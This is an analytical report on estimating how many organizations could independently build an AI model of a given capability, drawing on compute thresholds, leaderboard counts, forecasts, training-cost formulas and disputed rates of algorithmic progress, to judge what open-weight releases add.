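# Estimating How Many Actors Could Independently Build an AI Model of a Given Capability

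## What is being counted and why

The effect of publishing an AI model's weights depends on who gains something they could not have built or obtained anyway. If only one company can build a model that strong, publication gives it to everyone else. Publication changes much less when forty other organizations can build an equivalent and a rival has already put one up for download. Anyone judging a release therefore has to estimate how many others could have built a model as capable. The evidence for this is partial, because the developers of the strongest models disclose little about how they make them.

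In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined an open model's marginal risk as how much it increases the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argued that keeping a model private delays only the actors who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A state agency or a rich competitor may steal weights, train on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release, while defenders with little money often have none of those options. Misjudging what a release adds to these alternatives can do permanent damage, because a developer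 cannot recall copies of published weights.

### Weights, compute and the frontier

A present-day AI model is a network of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeatedly, over an immense body of examples. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips to run them has a working copy of the model. Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. An open release is the publication of a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

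Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes less computing and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so the size of the pre-training run is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be.

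The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and it moves fast. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it.

### Two effects of falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how the number of capable developers changes as training gets cheaper. If i dollars buy b = h(i) computing operations, and b operations yield performance p = a(b), then p = a(h(i)). Both functions improve over time, because chipmakers sell more operations per dollar and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result.

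Image recognition shows how quickly the cost of a given result can fall. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the number needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the first trend would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of about 40, for a combined factor of about 160. Actual costs fell by at least that much, from more than $1,000 to train a classifier to that accuracy in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

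In this model, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. The number of actors who can reach a given level is the number whose budgets exceed its falling cost, so it can only grow unless budgets shrink too. The actor with the largest budget leads at the frontier, and cheaper training does not change which actor that is.

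Their illustration has three actors: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At the start, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". One round of improvement brings it within the large investor's reach, a second within the company's, and a third within the individual's. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the same work by Heim and Pilz, adds a more dangerous capability, Y, which the large investor reaches at about the time the company reaches X. At that point, two actors can build a model with X and one can build a model with Y.

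The simple model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that actors use only AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Spending rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which widens their lead. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Advances now spread through leaks, job changes and parallel discovery, so the count rises more slowly than the simple model implies. Actors can also use a hosted service, steal weights or download published ones. Latecomers can catch up with the leaders where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so latecomers have had plenty of time to match them. Pilz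 and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claims about the slopes, so the model shows which way the count moves, but the size of the change has to be estimated from other evidence.

### Four choices behind every count

An estimate has to state the capability level, the date, what counts as one actor, and the route.

A capability level is a fixed score on a stated test or index, such as GPT-4's score in March 2023. It stays the same as the best models improve, so "as good as the best model available" is not a capability level. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct technical measure such as a model's error in predicting text, from capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly while capabilities may appear abruptly, so two models with nearly equal scores can differ on the task that worries a regulator. Commey therefore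 asks whether a substitute is adequate for a specified use. A model may be an adequate substitute for another in finding software vulnerabilities but not in carrying out an autonomous intrusion.

The count depends on the date because of the access effect. GPT-4 was the first training run above 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that size.

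An actor is an organization or state that decides for itself whether to train or release a model. One actor can build several models, so a list of models must be grouped by actor before it yields a count of actors. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek post-trained the second from the first. Even under this rule, OpenAI alone accounts for eight of the 33 models above. Chip ownership is not enough to identify actors either, because some developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns. A developer that rents chips and a cloud company that also trains models are two actors, and an estimator must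 not credit the same chips to both.

An actor can reach a given capability level in four ways. It can train a model from scratch, with its own design, data and pre-training run. It can replicate a published recipe, which saves much of the trial and error but still requires paying for the run. It can distil a stronger model by training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that someone else built. Or it can modify open weights by downloading a finished model and training it further.

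A builder is an actor able to produce a model of the given capability by the stated date without being given its weights. Training from scratch and replication both qualify. Distillation also qualifies because the actor receives a teacher model's outputs, not its weights, although it requires an existing teacher and cannot by itself advance the frontier. However, if the only teacher an actor can get is the model whose release is in question, the distilled copy is not independent of that release.

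Modifying open weights does not count as building a model independently, because it starts from what the release supplies. If it did, every organization able to download and adjust the weights would count as a builder on the day of release, and the estimate would imply that the release had added nothing. Customizing an open model also typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, according to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. NTIA expects the gap to widen.

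Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, is a hard case. It launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and, after users spotted traces of another model, confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Moonshot's base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Although Cursor did most of the training, it depended on another company's release, so Composer 2 does not make it a builder. That may soon change, because Cursor has begun training new models from scratch and will use SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The same partnership gave SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, the right to buy Cursor for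 $60 billion. If SpaceX bought Cursor, the two would count as one actor.

If only training from scratch counts as building a model at GPT-4's level, the count includes the organizations that can pay for and run a large pre-training job. Counting distillation adds smaller groups with access to a stronger model. Counting modification as well adds anyone who can download and adapt a model like Kimi K2.5, which could mean thousands of organizations whose ability to build a model has not improved.

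Existing open models still affect how much difference a new release makes, because they are among the things that people could have "obtained anyway". In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, the company's 2025 open-weight models, to be small, partly because of how gpt-oss compared with open models already available. They also recommended weighing absolute risk, because developers could repeat this argument for a series of releases, each a little stronger than the last, until open models reached a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large jump.

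### Has built, could build, would build

The claims that an actor has built a model of a given level, could build one, and would build one are easily confused. "Has built" is a matter of record. Counting those cases gives an imperfect lower bound on the number of actors that could build one, since some developers keep models secret and others have lost the staff or chips they once had. "Could build" is a judgement about whether the actor can bring together the money, chips, data and skill by the stated date. In this report, "builders" means actors that could build the model. "Would build" also requires that the actor intends to build it and is free to do so.

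A company can have enough chips to train a frontier model and still not train one. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI capped the size of model that Microsoft could train, Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025, when the company announced a new team to build its own advanced models. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI unit, told the magazine. An analyst who had counted chips a year earlier would have correctly listed Microsoft among the companies able to train at the frontier, but would have been wrong to expect it to do so.

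Commey's model explicitly accounts for willingness by having each actor choose how much effort to put into acquiring a substitute. An actor chooses more effort when the capability is worth more to it or when acquiring a substitute is easier. An open release probably changes that choice, since a firm that can download a good model for free has less reason to pay for a training run. The number of actors who train such models after a release may therefore understate how many would have done so without it.

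The number of actors who would build the model is the right baseline for measuring what its release added, because an actor who could have built it but never would have still gains from the release. The number who could build it is easier to estimate from public evidence, and is the more cautious guide to what a determined government might manage if others withheld their models.

### GPT-4 and Grok 3

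The method can be illustrated by asking how many actors could now build a model as capable as GPT-4 was in March 2023, and how many could carry out a training run as large as Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and the length of the run. It estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, some 22 times as much. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP.

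GPT-4's ability is a capability level, whereas the size of Grok 3's training run is an amount of compute. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level falls every year as algorithms and data improve, a trend known as software progress. OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and a newcomer should need fewer. A run of Grok 3's size takes 4.6 × 10^26 operations in any year, and only the price of those operations falls. The number of actors who can match GPT-4's ability should therefore grow faster than the number who can match Grok 3's scale.

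For the GPT-4 level, the work goes in this order:

1. Count the developers who have already reached the level.
2. Estimate what a training run to that level costs at the stated date.
3. Count the organizations that own or can rent enough chips for it.
4. Take out those that lack the skill or the data, and mark those that would not try.
5. Add the actors who could get there more cheaply by distillation.
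6. Measure the lag, the time that followers have taken to match earlier models, and see whether the count fits it.
7. Combine the results into a range, and check the method against past forecasts.
8. Work out the counterfactual contribution of an open release, meaning the access it gives beyond what actors would have had without it over a stated period.

For a run of Grok 3's size distillation drops out, since its whole appeal is that it avoids such a run.

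## Counting the developers already known to have done it

The easiest actors to count are those that have already built a model at the chosen capability level. Analysts count them either by the computing power used in training or by test scores, and the two methods give different counts at GPT-4's level.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The standard count by compute is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), developers announced about two such models a month during 2024.

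To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organizations and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights. It also searched leaderboards for models that matched the lowest-scoring of three models already on its list: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, it used China-focused leaderboards and a slightly lower threshold.

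Epoch AI then estimated each candidate's training compute. When a developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, the compute can be calculated directly. Many developers disclose neither, so for their language models Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knew, and read off the compute that matched the new model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Newer models need less compute for the same score, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

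To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model at a time and estimated it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which matters mainly for models close to the line. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the line.

Some entries rest on even looser reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and o3 do much of their computing when they answer, so their scores are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train them. Epoch AI included them because OpenAI had the chips and probably built them on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. It included the video generators Sora and Veo because viewers preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta reported as just under the threshold. Of the 33 entries, Epoch AI labels nine high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative.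 It found another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

### From 33 models to 12 actors

Grouping the list by developer gives 12 actors in four countries.

| Country | Developers, with number of models on the list |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Inflection 2, Meta 2, xAI 2, Nvidia 1 |
| China | Zhipu 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 |
| France | Mistral 2 |
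| Saudi Arabia | Aramco 1 |

Three of the 12 developers (Aramco, Huawei and Inflection) are counted only because of models within about 10% of the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 using Epoch AI's own figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10^25 because Inflection had reported using that much for the model's predecessor, which Inflection-2.5 outperformed. Slightly lower estimates for all three developers would cut the count to nine.

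The 22 unresolved models could raise the count, but by fewer than 22. Of the video generators Kling and Seedance, for example, only Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, could add an actor, because Seedance's developer, ByteDance, is already on the list. Microsoft has no entry at all, although Epoch AI reviewed its releases. This is consistent with the contractual cap on the size of Microsoft's models.

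When models are grouped by developer, a model that one organization built by further training another's weights counts for the organization that did the pre-training, for the reason given in the case of Cursor. Two developers that merge count as one from the date of the merger. The Epoch AI dataset described in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists Google and DeepMind separately among the leading developers, because Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team only in April 2023. A count for any later date should have one entry for both. The dataset also credits a joint model to every organization involved. That is reasonable in a history of who contributed, but it inflates a count of actors, because a university that helped a company with one model has not shown that it could train the next one alone.

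Developers that have left the field need to be counted separately. Inflection has built a model above 10^25 FLOP, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and few analysts would list it among the developers able to build one now. Excluding it leaves 11 developers.

### Who has matched GPT-4

Compute is a proxy for ability, and the question in the running example is how many developers have matched GPT-4's ability. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, offers a rough answer. Visitors to the site ask two models the same question and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into ratings.

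In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted 18 organizations with models rated above the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 70 such models in all. A year earlier he had found none. The rule on derivatives excludes two of the 18. Princeton's entry was a retrained version of Google's Gemma 2, and the start-up NexusFlow built its Athene models on weights from Meta and Alibaba. That leaves 16 actors at the end of 2024.

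By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models, with the same version of GPT-4 at number 307. Judging by their names, the models above it came from about 29 developers, and there may be more, since Arena's overview does not name every model it ranks. The newcomers since Willison's tally include the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan, as well as IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The count falls to about 27 without NexusFlow, which is still on the list, and Prime Intellect, which built INTELLECT-3 by further training a Zhipu model.

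The count depends on the test. On Arena's ranking for software questions alone, GPT-4 is number 313, and the start-up Reka, whose best model is one place above GPT-4 overall, falls one place below it. Princeton's entry has also fallen below GPT-4 since 2024. Each of these changes alters the count by one developer. A larger worry is that the votes may not measure capability well. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which has roughly three billion weights and is small enough to run on a phone, outranks GPT-4. Three years of better training explain part of this, but people voting on everyday chat also reward tone and layout, which a small model can learn more easily than it can store GPT-4's breadth of knowledge. A harder test would probably remove a few of the 27 developers, mostly those with a single small or old model ranked just above GPT-4.

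### Why the two counts disagree

Epoch AI's list and Willison's tally are about six months apart and share only eight developers. Epoch AI's list includes four that Willison's tally lacks: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Inflection. Willison's tally has ten that are not on Epoch AI's list, including Alibaba, Amazon, Tencent and DeepSeek.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer matching GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Yet the model ranks 88 places above GPT-4 on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard. Developers had learned to train better models with the same compute, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute, no longer separated the models that matched GPT-4 from those that did not.

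The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In its mid-2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.6 with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.1 with about 5 × 10^26. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from others, but the scores differ by less than the margin of error despite a more than hundredfold difference in compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores within a third of a point of OpenAI's GPT-5 with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. A 2026 count that included only models above 10^25 FLOP would therefore leave out DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

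For GPT-4's level, the leaderboard is the better place to start, and the compute list adds developers that rarely appear on Western leaderboards. Adding ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco to the 27 gives about 30. By Epoch AI's estimates, ByteDance's model took slightly more compute than GPT-4 and the other two about half as much. Compute on that scale does not prove that a model matches GPT-4, so these three are less certain than the rest.

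Counting the developers that have completed a training run of Grok 3's size requires compute estimates, and very few are public for runs that large. In Epoch AI's data, only Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from xAI, have published estimates at or above 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is next, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. A count of one developer is surely too low, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have released too little information to support them. At the frontier, the number of known runs now depends mostly on which developers disclose enough information.

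### Two forecasts of model numbers

Two forecasts from spring 2025 project the compute-based count into the future. Both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's total AI compute. They assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, used 90% of the training compute. They also assume that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of each year's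 training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different draws and report the median and a 90% range.

Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest run from spending on the cluster, the compute a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Spending per cluster levels off at $30 billion in a conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in an aggressive one. Epoch AI then takes the historical spread of compute across notable models and adjusts it to fit an assumed number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It draws each year's models from the adjusted spread, with the number drawn set by how many notable models are published that year.

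The table gives the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP in each forecast.

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: median (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning expect 77 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a range for 2028 of 103 to 306. By the end of 2026 they also expect 24 models above 10^26 FLOP and two above 10^27. Grok 3's run used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the number of models at or above its size by then would be between two and 24.

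Both forecasts count models rather than actors, so a developer that trains a new model every six months adds to the total each time. The totals are cumulative, so they don't fall when actors merge or give up. Both forecasts also omit unannounced models and rank models by scale, so another model like DeepSeek-V3 would again fall below the threshold. The database is also incomplete for models well behind the frontier. Epoch AI knows of at least 324 models that probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, but fewer than half meet its notability criteria. The same gap will open at 10^25 FLOP as the frontier advances. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

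Kumar and Manning's assumption about the largest training run does at least limit how many developers could train at that scale. If the run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two could, and if it takes 5%, at most 20 could. The assumption allows both shares, so the limit could be anywhere from two to 20.

Epoch AI's count of models near the largest run is more informative. The median year since 2010 has had three such models. Their number has grown by about 11% a year, a trend that Epoch AI considers weak, while the number of notable models of all sizes has grown by 18% a year. Extending the 11% trend gives 11 models near the largest run in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. Seven models would mean at most seven actors with a publicly known run near the top, and fewer if OpenAI or Google trains two.

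Kumar and Manning get a higher figure, a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Much of the difference probably comes from the years each team used. Kumar and Manning's data begin in 2017, and they found between seven and 19 such models a year from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI's median includes the early 2010s, when few laboratories trained large models. The recent years are more like the present, so the true number is more likely to be above seven than below it. By either estimate, the yearly number of models this close to the largest grows slowly or not at all, while the number above any fixed threshold rises steeply.

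That difference matters for Grok 3, whose training run was the largest known in February 2025. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, it will be ten times the size of Grok 3's after about 18 months, in the summer of 2026. From then on, the number of models near the frontier no longer limits how many actors can train at Grok 3's scale.

### Official counts

Governments can require companies to report what outside analysts have to infer. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months. It would also have covered any company acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. In its analysis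 of the rule's effect on small businesses, the department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded these thresholds.

The range could be this wide because the department needed only to show that the rule would affect a few large companies, and any number up to 15 would do. The department had better information than most, since in January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models, but their answers are confidential. The estimate also includes companies that own a large cluster but train nothing at that scale. The department noted that its compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most of the companies it counted presumably qualified through their clusters or their plans. The estimate covers only US persons, which includes foreign companies' US operations but not a developer working in Hangzhou or Paris.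 President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports that could have narrowed the range never began.

The European Union may produce a successor to Epoch AI's list. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's list would be more authoritative than Epoch AI's for the models it includes, but it would still need grouping by developer. As Kumar and Manning point out, the Act also does not cover models offered only outside the EU, such as those sold only in China.

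### What nobody announces

Public counts include only developers that chose to reveal something, such as a product, a leaderboard entry or model weights. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that companies might train large models without disclosing them, and said they did not know how many had. They considered how many organizations could train such models a useful question, but beyond the scope of their work.

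When they looked through Chinese-language results on the search engine Baidu, they found many large models they had not come across in English. They also could not say how much compute had gone into a chatbot that ByteDance was running inside TikTok. A year later ByteDance was on Epoch AI's list, with a model estimated at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. So at least some of the undercount is a delay that later research corrects.

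Secret state projects are harder to count. Government institutions developed two of the 81 models in Rahman and colleagues' dataset, and both were public. A military or intelligence agency that trained its own model would have no reason to enter it on a leaderboard or describe it in a paper, so the absence of such models from every list is weak evidence that none exist.

Epoch AI argues that the largest models at any time are probably public, while smaller ones may not be. This is persuasive for companies, which need customers and investors to know what they have. A government would struggle to hide a purchase as large as the cluster that trained Grok 3, which cost an estimated $4 billion, or the power supply such a cluster needs. A model at GPT-4's level now takes a small fraction of that hardware, and a ministry or a large company could buy that much without attracting much attention. There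 are therefore likely to be more secret builders at GPT-4's level than at Grok 3's scale, and the 30 or so known actors at GPT-4's level should be read as a minimum.

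## Estimating what a training run costs today

The count of about 30 developers at GPT-4's level includes only those that tried and said so publicly. How many others could do it depends first on what such a training run would cost now. The cost has fallen a long way since 2023, but researchers disagree so much about how fast that extending their estimates to December 2026 gives anything from a few hundred dollars to a few million.

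### The cost formula

A simple formula gives the computing budget for a whole project:

B = K × Q × C × D ÷ U

Q is the training compute of the final run, in FLOP. C is the on-demand rental price of one FLOP on a chip running at its full rated speed. U, the utilization, is the average share of that speed that the chips reach, since they spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. D is the fraction of the on-demand price that the developer pays after discounts for booking ahead or for owning the chips. K, the overhead, is the project's total computing, including experiments, failed runs and tests, divided by the computing for the final run.

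OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In 2022 Google Cloud rented out Nvidia's A100 chip for about $0.0026 per 10^15 FLOP, so Q × C comes to about $800,000. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have reached a U of 0.5, a D of 0.3 and a K of 2, for a total just under $1 million. A small team on a one-year rental contract, with a U of 0.3, a D of 0.63 and a K of 5, would have needed about $8.6 million for the same model. A more skilled team tends to do better on all three terms.

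OpenAI paid much more for GPT-3 because it went first and had older chips. The final run cost an estimated $12 million, and all the computing for the project cost an estimated $49 million, so K was about 4. Two years later, Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, spending about $1.7 million on the final run and about $6 million in total. The GPT-3 estimates are uncertain (the 90% range for the final run is $5 million to $33 million), but the drop is far too large to be explained by estimation error. Most of it came from hardware. Meta used A100s, which rented for a similar price to OpenAI's V100s and can be up to six times as efficient.

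Meta could have spent even less. In March 2022 DeepMind published what became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. By that law, a model with about 15 billion weights could match GPT-3, which has 175 billion, if it were trained on more text, and the training would take a third of the compute. Anyone who read the paper could make this reduction in Q for free.

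### What computing costs now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, puts the growth in chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Rental prices have not tracked this trend closely. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, so 10^15 FLOP at full speed now costs between $0.0008 and $0.0010. That is roughly a third of the A100 price in 2022, which means computing per dollar has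 risen by only 25% to 35% a year.

H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the past year, as Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported in November, with some analysts blaming tight credit. The newer B200 cost 28% more to rent by the hour in November than in May, and 14% more on a two-year contract, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026). However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut. The 49% trend is therefore a fair guide to the next several years but not to the next several months. An estimate for today should use today's rent, which already reflects any hardware progress that has reached the market. Applying the 49% as well would count that progress twice.

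### Software progress: 3×, 10× or 60× a year

The larger uncertainty is in Q. The standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their starting point was a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting text, L, depends on its number of weights n and the amount of training text d:

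L = E + a/n^α + b/d^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a, b, α and β are constants. The researchers then let each weight and each word of text count for more each year, as if n and d were growing exponentially, and found the growth rates that best fitted the 231 results. Training compute is roughly 6 × n × d, so adding the two growth rates gives a growth rate for compute. They tried about 90 versions of the model and kept the one that best predicted results that had not been used to fit it.

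"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and measures performance by how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made from post-training.

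*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher number. Scher separates two rates that people often confuse. The first is how fast better methods would raise the frontier if compute stayed fixed. The second is catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up is the relevant rate for counting potential builders, and it should be faster because a follower knows the capability is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the first model's output.

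Scher's method is to draw lines on a graph. Pick a score on a capability index, in this case one that the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes from ten benchmarks. Find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Plot the compute of those record-setters against their release dates, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and fit a straight line. The slope is the yearly fall. Scher did this for scores at intervals of five, using models from 2023 to 2025, and got these results among others:

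| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |

The median across all the scores is 16× a year. The weighted average is 57×, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, with less weight on the lowest scores and none on the highest. After allowing for the weakness of the method and for other studies, Scher estimates 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

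The method is sensitive to outliers, which is why it returns estimates as far apart as 2× and 30,000×. The line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, a very large run. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, some lines showed compute falling more than a billion-fold a year. The method is also biased because it keeps only the model that used the least compute at each level. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that error sets the line, whereas an overestimate usually drops out. An early version of the analysis produced 200× because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

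One critic argued in a comment on the post that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the result. When Scher excluded them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections held up better. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks or let the questions leak into the training text. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, and training compute doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. For one capability level over the following year, the critic forecast a fall of about 13× and Scher about 20×, which are much closer together than the 3× and 60× that began the dispute.

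Anson Ho, the first author of the 3× paper, has also given a higher estimate, putting software progress at around 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. By then Ho had co-written a second paper that gave 6×, 10× or 20× depending on the method. A comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with about the same compute five years later, implies 2× to 5×. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and concedes a serious objection to the original paper, which assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times lower.

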